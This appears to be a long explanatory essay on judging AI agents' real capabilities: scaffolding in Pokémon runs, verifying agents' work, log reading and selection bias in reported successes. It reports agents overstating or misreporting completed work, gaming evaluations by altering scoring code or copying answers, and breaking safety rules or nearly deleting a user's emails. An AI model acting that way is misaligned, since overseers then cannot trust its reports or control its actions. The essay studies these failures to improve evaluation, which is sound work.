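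In these results, both the scaffold and the model mattered. Whether a model made any progress depended on the scaffold, and with the same scaffold some models were several times faster than others. The range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a reason for caution, because the same model with the same tools could take three times as long on one attempt as on another.

Dividing the credit is harder when both parts change at once, as they did on the Claude stream. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps. There it had to push boulders onto floor switches, and it failed for months. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to the model's poor eyesight. One commenter on the post disagrees, having watched the model notice the odd-looking tile and dismiss it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning.

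For Opus 4.7, Hershey added the zoom tool and the stored screenshots, and the model won. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the zoom, so the zoom may not explain the win. Some viewers thought the model benefited more from the new ability to press a button several times in one step, which saved it a lot of work in random battles. It also had some luck, because it had thrown away an item that let earlier models escape from caves and so lose their progress on the puzzles. But Hershey had by then removed some aids, including the critic and various hints about the graphics. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newer scaffold, so we can't measure the model's improvement from this run, although the post's view that it was gradual seems reasonable.

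### How little scaffolding is enough in 2026

The Fable 5 result is the strongest sign that models now need less of this help. Anthropic presents it that way, noting that earlier Claude models struggled with *FireRed* even with additional tools. But as qingze complains, the company published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts, so readers can't fully check how much help the model had.

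qingze wrote a scaffold of about 800 lines that gives the model one screenshot per turn and its own notes, and lets it press buttons and rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, the model summarises what has happened and the scaffold discards the older images. The game doesn't pause while the model thinks. Fable 5 won the first badge for $65.40, and the whole run of 2,000 turns cost $73.50. This confirms the early part of Anthropic's claim, though only on a single attempt. qingze thinks that finishing the game is now a matter of budget, and estimates that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. I am less sure, since earlier models also made steady progress until they got stuck in one cave or building for weeks.

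The model also had help from the many guides people have written to Pokémon games, some of which it had evidently learned from. Its instructions told it not to rely on what it remembered about the games. Yet in the logs, it wrote down the errand to fetch "Oak's Parcel", including which city to visit and whom to talk to, 141 turns before the game mentioned it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, a later article, qingze attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs, though this is a rough judgement. "With vision alone" therefore describes only what the scaffold supplied, since the model already knew things about the game.

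Even the short instructions contain human help. In an earlier run, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. A person diagnosed the failure and changed the instructions, which now tell the model to treat its notes as guesses and test them again. Readers who see only the final run would miss this help.

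The program Jev, which finished *Red* in September 2026, is at the other extreme. It chooses from a list of options and assigns a confidence level to its choice, but it isn't a language model. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and changed the options, or their wording, when Jev got stuck. The developer and viewers of the stream also helped, and the project's list of changes to the scaffold had 474 entries. Another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and that version never left the first town. The people and the language model that wrote the options did a large part of the playing.

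Models have also improved at games other than Pokémon. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely beat that card game a few months earlier, but now win over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run through that puzzle game cost $571. A reader would want to know what the scaffold supplied before comparing this run with Fable 5's, because "autonomously" could describe almost any row of the Pokémon table.

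Memory is the one aid that even qingze's bare scaffold included. A long game produces far more text and pictures than a model can take in at once, so the model needs some way to keep the important facts. qingze gave it a blank page and let it decide what to write.

Memory can take more human work than that. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a company staffed by AI agents, and a person had to build the agents' memory system. That work counts as set-up or as a task-specific tool, depending on how closely the system was fitted to the company. Even if all of a company's staff are agents, it doesn't follow that they run it by themselves, since HurumoAI's agents depended on a person's work to remember what they had done.

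## Checking whether the work was done

An agent usually ends a run by listing its changes and reporting that the job is complete. This closing message is among the weakest evidence that the work was done, though it is the easiest to get.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such messages with what the agents had done. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so every agent could have read them all. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4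 per cent of these incomplete runs, they misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap.

Skipping files made these reviews worse, although a good human reviewer might also skip files that don't matter. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

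False reports are common in ordinary work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37.24 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share containing a falsehood is probably lower. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The most common fault was overstated success, at 69.3 per cent.

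In one case, a user reported that a database was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block did.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't help much. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their chance of success with their results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro on 22 per cent, and all three overestimated their chances.

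None of these findings implies that the agents meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, since it may reward working code and confident announcements that the work is done, while the accuracy of a report is harder to measure. The agent's closing message is still useful as a list of claims to check.

There are four ways to check whether an agent did the work, from least to most effort: opening the product, running independent tests, asking someone who would have to use the result, and reading the log.

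### Opening the product and running tests

Opening the product and trying it takes minutes. The owner of the invoicing program could enter a price of 200 with a 10 per cent discount and see whether the total is 180. This check catches work that is missing or plainly broken, such as the first release of Cursor's browser or the sound switch in the CRUX team's iPhone app.

Users who check an agent's work by trying it out will miss any problem they don't think to test for, and they can't see how the agent did the work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives the example of an agent that fakes a 3D rendering with an image generator. A client who only looks at the picture may never notice that there is no 3D model behind it.

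Tests can cover thousands of cases that nobody would try by hand, and anyone can rerun them after the next change. They are independent only if the agent didn't write them and couldn't edit them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, uses such tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

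Even a large set of tests can miss faults, as Bun's did. An agent may also produce a correct result while acting in ways its owner would never accept. In November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday office tasks, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. The agent broke a safety rule in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met the benchmark's requirements for correctness, about one in ten, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*.

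Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench problem whose tests require a particular function name that the problem description doesn't, so many valid solutions fail.

### Asking the people who would maintain the code

A program may pass its tests and still be one that nobody wants to maintain. To find out how often this happens, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The agents ran five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

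Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR checked how strict these four were by mixing in 47 patches that people had written and the same projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones. METR used this as its baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

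Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. Across all the problems in the sample, the models' automatic test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some patches were rejected only for code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but had a more serious fault, either breaking something else or failing to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejections were for quality alone. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models of its time.

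METR also converted both verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The figures are uncertain because few of the problems are long enough to estimate them precisely, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

METR sets out several limits of the study. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the review, which a human contributor would normally do. Better instructions might have removed many of the complaints about style, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some human patches. They also ignored the normal rule that a patch must come with its own tests, which favoured the agents.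 The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study gives reason to distrust the test scores of late-2026 agents but doesn't measure how wrong those scores are. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

The maintainers also examined 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one of those problems. METR didn't choose the patches at random, but the result suggests that the tests for these three projects were more often too lenient than too strict.

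A prospective user can judge things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the result suits its purpose and whether anyone could build on it. But this takes hours of an expert's time, and one expert's opinion is unreliable. These maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

### Giving researchers an agent's answer to their own question

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines each, which a maintainer can judge fairly quickly. Research is much harder to judge. Academic journals and conferences rely on reviewers who don't know the authors, but these reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, and each time they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

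In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have learned the answer in training or found it on the web, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The experimenters used research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was how to separate a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into individual traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising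 approaches and helped set the budgets.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for renting graphics processors, its own computer, open web access and, in the end, six days to work. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and use a subagent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee.

People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions. They extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". They also asked for a rewrite because the drafts were almost unreadable.

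The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty set-ups on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, nine of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 ("Reject") and the paper on the detector a 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa, an author of the original work on personas, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". But the literature review impressed both reviewers, the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early ones, and each paper contained minor findings of interest. In the paper on personas, for example, the agent trained a model to imitate the style of a misbehaving model, and the trained model did not pick up the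 bad behaviour.

### Five ways the research failed

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures, starting with poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The agents tested sensible ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped the ideas when the first results were disappointing. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

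The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The subagent that acted as referee never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance, whereas a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or put the question differently.

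The agents also didn't abandon an approach that was leading nowhere. The detector agent had ruled out all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, and it spent the rest of the six days on a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. It could have started a subagent with a clean memory to try something new, but it never changed course. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had nothing worth publishing.

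The agents also used their resources poorly. Both could check their remaining money, processor time and hours at any time, yet both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think models are poor at judging how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

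The agents lost track of their instructions as the run went on. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The team had bought a review for each agent, but only one of the two used it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

To check whether the problems came from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, the team repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. Again the experiments were too small and the paper contributed nothing new. The agent did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial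 shifts. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the repeat can't separate their effects, but it makes it less likely that the problems came from a fault specific to OpenClaw.

### How much the two rejections prove

The rejections are better established than their cause, which the team's co-authors disagree about. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

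The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, was also a co-author of the original detector paper. The agents' own referee had no such stake and reached a similar verdict, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good paper. Still, a non-expert can see that a paper is over the page limit, or that the personas paper had no charts in its main text while the original had 15.

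Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. This could have influenced which papers they chose and how they read the results. They surveyed collaborators with different views beforehand and published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that has since become public. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's shorter account, they write that they would like to include people who disagree with them in the core team next time.

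The study used a very small sample of two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what it can do in advanced AI research. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question, budget and six days, so it is hard to say how far below a person the Opus agents fell. The papers' original authors had taken much longer, but more time might not have helped the agents, which left much of their budget unused.

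The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that two strong agents from mid-2026, given ample resources, could do the engineering of a research project for days with little help. Their answers to an open question fell clearly short of what experts in the field would publish.

### Reading the log

Kirgis and colleagues could explain the rejections only because they had spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. The finished papers don't show that an agent planned 42 hours of exploration and did five.

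Reading the log takes the most work of the four checks, and it is the only one that shows how the agent got its result. A reader can look first for shortcuts, where the agent gets the right answer without doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found the finished repair in a project's saved history, found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs, and altered the scoring code on METR's own tasks. In the log of the invoicing run, an edit to the test file would be the sign of a shortcut.

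A reader can find invented facts by tracing a figure or name in the product back to the tool result it should have come from. The CRUX team discovered their agent's made-up telephone number this way. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught all five, so these incidents appear only in the logs. To find abandoned instructions, the reader can look for the action that carried out each original instruction.

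Logs can also show that a failure was not the agent's fault. In some benchmarks, errors in using the tools account for half or more of the failed tasks, so a low score may reflect a badly built scaffold. But logs don't show whether the product is any good, since an agent can carry out every step honestly and competently and still produce a paper that nobody wants to publish.

If a program works and the job only has to be done once, it is often reasonable for the user not to care how the agent did it. But someone who reports an experiment usually wants to predict what agents will do next time. If the agent copied a repair from the project's history, its success is not evidence of how agents would do on a project without such a history.

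### Using models to read long logs

A run of several days produces more text than anyone wants to read, so evaluators increasingly give the reading to another model. The position paper on log analysis recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Decide what the reading is meant to establish, such as whether a score is too high.
2. Make sure that the log is complete, including every instruction the agent received. Without the instructions, nobody can tell a shortcut from a permitted method.
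3. Read some logs by hand, and turn a vague question ("did the agent cheat?") into a precise written rule. Let a model apply the rule, then compare its verdicts with human ones on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly raised the score.

The paper applies this to the benchmark τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle customer service for an airline. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. Two models read the logs of these tasks and judged whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task themselves. They found that 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline's own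 policy. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent got right five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Removing tasks because agents fail them will raise any score, so this result depends on the researchers having correctly judged those tasks faulty.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules, for instance by granting an undeserved refund, about four times as often.

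One objection is that if an agent's account of its work is unreliable, a model's account of the agent's log may be too, and checking that model with another leads to an endless regress. Another is that having a strong model read very long logs repeatedly is expensive. The position paper replies that finding one described behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a competent reader. The reading model also goes through each log only a few times, which costs less than running more tests.

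Yang and colleagues offer some evidence for this reply. They gave GPT-6 Astra 419 work reports with the logs behind them, and asked in one plain sentence whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Its verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human verdicts, on a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms. The score rose to 93 when they gave it a detailed guide to the usual kinds of false claim. The same team wrote the guide and supplied the human verdicts, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

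People can stop the regress by checking a sample of the model's verdicts, as both teams did. This works less well for behaviour that nobody has thought to describe, because a model applying a written rule can overlook a new kind of shortcut. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools for reading logs can make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. They cite the investigation into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this introduced its own limitations and biases.

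A user with a single log can still get much of the benefit with little effort by asking a second model to match each claim in the closing message to the log entry that supports it, then personally checking a few of those entries.

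## Allowing for the runs nobody reported

A run can pass all these checks and still be the only success among hundreds of attempts. People tend to publish results that surprise or amuse them and forget the rest, so published runs give a distorted picture of how agents usually perform. For example, when agents first became popular in the spring of 2023, a few journalists tried the software that others were praising and described what went wrong.

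### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of an Edinburgh software company, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a role and a few goals. Auto-GPT sent GPT-4 those goals, a list of commands such as searching the web or writing a file, and as much of the recent history as would fit. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan, criticism of its own work and the next command. Once the user approved the command, Auto-GPT ran it and the loop began again.

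Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who had hoped to automate an entire company, created BabyAGI, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm*. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that the model worked through an explicit list of tasks in a loop. It carried out a task, created new ones and reordered the list, while a database stored the results for later steps. At first, "carrying out" a task only meant writing text about it. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

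Auto-GPT gained more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month, according to New Atlas' *The insane promise*. A star is a bookmark, so it doesn't show that anyone ran the program. People posted their successes on Twitter. One user wrote that Auto-GPT had built him a website in under three minutes, "All by itself." Others showed agents looking for sales leads or writing and testing software. Joshua Browder gave Auto-GPT access to his bank account and email, and said it had saved him $217.85.

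New Atlas found that the achievements in these stories were smaller than the posts suggested. A "whole website" could be just a contact form on a coloured background. Browder's savings came mainly from cancelled subscriptions and a complaint about in-flight Wi-Fi. He is also the chief executive of DoNotPay, whose app was part of the set-up, and New Atlas suspects the app handled most of the task.

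The New Atlas tester then set up four agents. The best one found five campfire songs and saved the lyrics and chords to files. It then kept browsing music websites for more songs until the tester stopped it, by which point it had made 94 requests and cost about 45 cents. A second agent, meant to design a birthday card, worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had been given with three short bullet points. A third, meant to find news stories, got stuck in a loop of searches almost at once. The last, a social-media manager, produced a bland strategy document in 20 steps and then got stuck in the same way.

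Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* describes similar trouble. Avram Piltch asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented company and told it that the company collects no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, he had three pages, including a privacy policy under which the company might collect names and addresses. When he asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials, it wrote the first, replaced the whole list and started again at number one, repeating this until he shut it down.

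In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the investment firm Sequoia, Dan Chen called the public demonstrations "cherry-picked" and used the code to explain some of the failures. Agents got stuck when a command returned something unexpected. One was refused access to a tweet and didn't recognize that it might need to log in. Agents also tried to use things they had made up, such as a nonexistent file of the daughter's preferences that one tried to open while planning a birthday party. Chen wanted better browsing tools and agents that chose commands more reliably, but thought agents would also have to wait for better models.

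The basic loop has hardly changed since then, but the models have improved. Carlini's agents could resume a large project from notes and files in session after session, which the 2023 agents could not do even with five tutorials. Scaffolds have improved too, partly because they do less. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, recalls in *The Dot and the Swarm*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, that people used to build chains of prompts to lead a model through a task one step at a time. Newer models turned out to be better at planning the steps themselves.

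A 2023 post about a website that an agent built "all by itself" reads much like one from 2026. Readers who judged agents by such posts would have thought the agents of 2023 nearly as capable as today's.

### What one success among many attempts shows

Suppose 1,000 people each give the same agent the same task once. Everyone who succeeds posts about it, and nobody else does. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the chance of seeing at least one success is about 99.996 per cent. In general, with success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

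| True success rate | Average number of successes in 1,000 attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 50% | 500 | Almost exactly 100% |

An observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true. A success story is almost certain to appear whether the agent's success rate is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so seeing one gives almost no reason to favour either rate. But the same story is about ten times as probable at a rate of 1 per cent as at 0.01 per cent, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely should now be about 91 per cent confident in the higher one. A genuine success also rules out a rate of zero.

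So a selected success is good evidence that something is possible, but almost no evidence that it is usual. If a reader had instead picked one of the 1,000 people before anyone started, that person's success would be 50 times as probable at a success rate of 50 per cent as at 1 per cent, because the reader would have heard the result either way.

The more people try an agent, the weaker a single success story is as evidence of its ability. With a million attempts, even a success rate of one in a million gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Counting the stories helps only if we also know the number of attempts, since 100 successes could come from 200 attempts or from a million.

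Real users also give agents different tasks, and the stories that spread may come from the easiest tasks or the most skilled users. Such a story shows only what was possible with that person's task, tools and patience. Posts can also be mistaken. If an agent could never do a task, but each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly believing that it had, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success among 1,000 users. A post is therefore evidence that an agent can do a task only to the extent that someone has checked the work. Browder's savings, for example, may show what DoNotPay's software could do rather than what Auto-GPT could.

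### Failures shared as jokes

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 users each try it once, and users post only their failures, the chance of at least one posted failure is 99.996 per cent. That post shows that the agent sometimes fails, which few people dispute.

Some of the jokes are barely about the agent. Zvi's *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* collects reactions to OpenClaw, a scaffold that many people run as a personal assistant and that the CRUX team used for its iPhone app. One user celebrates going from two emails a week to none, with four hours' maintenance and $100 in model use a day. The joke is that the user had nothing worth automating, so it doesn't show how OpenClaw would handle a busy inbox.

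A single failure can also have a cause that wouldn't affect other users, such as a poor prompt, an old model or a small budget. Piltch complained that Auto-GPT gave him no chance to intervene before it finished its list of tasks. A reader replied that he could have typed comments between steps instead of just approving them. Chen's account of the code supports the reader, since the agent paused after each loop for input and took it into account. Piltch admits that he gave the agent too little detail, and better instructions might well have improved the vague text on his home page. But a lack of detail doesn't explain the problem with the privacy policy, because he had told the agent that the company collected no data.

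The choice of model matters at least as much. Mollick observes in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* (One Useful Thing, March 2026) that most people use AI through chatbots, usually in free versions with weaker models. Someone who tries a free chatbot and reports that "AI can't do my job" has tested neither a strong model nor an agent.

Harmful failures are an exception. iQOO Community's *Chat, Code, Claw* recounts that an agent used by Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, almost deleted all her emails. Her story doesn't show how often this happens. But a user deciding whether to hand over an inbox may not need to know, because even a small chance of losing it can outweigh the time saved. A single report can therefore matter a great deal, provided that it is true. Second Thoughts' *Clawdbot and Moltbook are a False Alarm* mentions an incident in which an OpenClaw user had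 to unplug the computer to stop the agent, and notes that some people think it was staged.

### Personal agents in 2026

OpenClaw repeated Auto-GPT's rise on a larger scale. Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that it had 196,000 GitHub stars, less than three months after its developer, Peter Steinberger, saved its first code. Users connect it to their email, calendar and other accounts and send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, but it can also start work by itself. According to Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, people posted that it had checked them in for flights, traded cryptocurrency and fought an insurance claim from start to finish.

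The insurance story is the most impressive, but *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days of the project becoming popular. If a million users had tried to fight an insurance claim with OpenClaw and one in 10,000 had succeeded, there would be about 100 true success stories. Far fewer people must have tried, but nobody knows how many. Some users who didn't report their results may have had an experience like that of the man quoted in *Humans Welcome to Observe*, who spent $300 in two days on what he thought were "fairly basic tasks".

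A user's report can also depend on when they write it. Second Thoughts quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who spent several days teaching OpenClaw to prepare a personal morning briefing. For "one precious day" it worked more or less as he had asked. The next morning, the message announcing the briefing never came. Over the following days, links didn't work, film listings lacked the details he wanted, and the agent forgot which services he had connected. If Newton had written about it on the good day, he would have honestly reported a success.

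Stark (2026), in *10 observations after four weeks with OpenClaw*, describes a similar reversal within 24 hours. One day his agent did some business work on the first attempt, and he wrote that it "blew my mind". The next day a change by Anthropic broke the connection, and he spent his Saturday evening repairing it. The model may have been just as capable on both days, but a user who depends on the whole system would have to count the second day as a failure.

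Second Thoughts concludes from users' reports that OpenClaw "doesn't work". The reports support this only in the sense that many users found the agent unreliable in early 2026. A stronger claim would go too far, because the reports of disappointment are also a selected sample.

Mollick's accounts are more careful than most. In March he used Dispatch, which lets people send instructions from their phone to Anthropic's agent on their computer, to have the agent check whether a graph in a presentation was up to date. The agent opened the slides and searched his computer for newer data, but got stuck when a website blocked a download. After Mollick gave it a link to a more recent paper, it cut out the newer graph and put it into the slide.

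A reader of One Useful Thing objected that Mollick must have known the graph was out of date before he asked. Mollick's wording doesn't prove that, since he only asked the agent to check. But he did supply the link, so the example shows that the agent could replace a graph once it had the right source, not that it would have found the source alone.

His stories from October involve more initiative. One of his agents told him that an email he had sent to his town about a permit had the wrong project number, and drafted a correction. He isn't sure how it spotted the mistake. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, at his request, asked the airline to extend it. He doesn't say whether the airline agreed.

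If the permit story is accurate, a personal agent can find a real error that nobody asked it to look for. This is a notable change in how much an agent can decide, since Auto-GPT's users had to set every goal themselves. Mollick also writes that his agents are increasingly finding his mistakes. He presumably bases this on many more cases than he describes, but two chosen examples can't confirm that it is happening more often. A reader would also need to know how many mistakes the agents missed and how many of their warnings were false. Mollick says that AI is still too limited to replace large amounts of human work.

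### Asking about the missing runs

Someone who has published a success can often supply the missing information, starting with the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Attempts with other prompts or models also count if the person would have published a success from any of them. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts when it announced that Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*.

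It also matters who chose the example, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the result. Piltch and the New Atlas tester had articles to write and could publish failures as easily as successes, so their results are probably less selected than the tweets. Mollick describes a more complicated case, OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that thousands of agents had proved a famous conjecture about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had started groups of agents on different problems and moved them to this one as they made progress. A correct proof would be valid however the problem was chosen, but it wouldn't show that the agents could solve any equally hard problem they were given.

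The most revealing question to ask about an experiment may be what failed first. Both qingze and Lin reported early failures, and the changes they made in response are part of the human help behind their later results. Someone who can't remember any failures was very lucky, had an easy task or didn't keep track.

If nobody can answer these questions, a reader can still repeat the task several times and count every run, including those that crash or make no progress. Even then, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the success rate.

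## Getting a success rate from a small set of tasks

Devin, a programming agent whose makers promised a fully autonomous software engineer, attracted a lot of enthusiasm in 2024 but few detailed accounts from users. A team at the AI company Answer.AI spent a month giving it their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks, and the list matches the reported totals of 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin succeeded at two of eight new projects, one of three research tasks, none of four analyses of existing code and none of five changes to existing projects.

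The successes were copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, tracking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, and researching how to build a chatbot. In one of the failures, Devin got stuck trying to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar. One tester spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a new feature, then wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

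### What 3 successes in 20 tasks can show

The observed success rate is 15 per cent, but an agent with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily have had the same result. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The method behind it would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. For small samples a good choice is the Wilson interval:

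(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of tasks (20) and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. If the true rate were 36 per cent, Devin would succeed at 7.2 tasks in 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The upper end is 36 per cent because three successes would then be 1.96 standard deviations below the average.

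| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9–23% |
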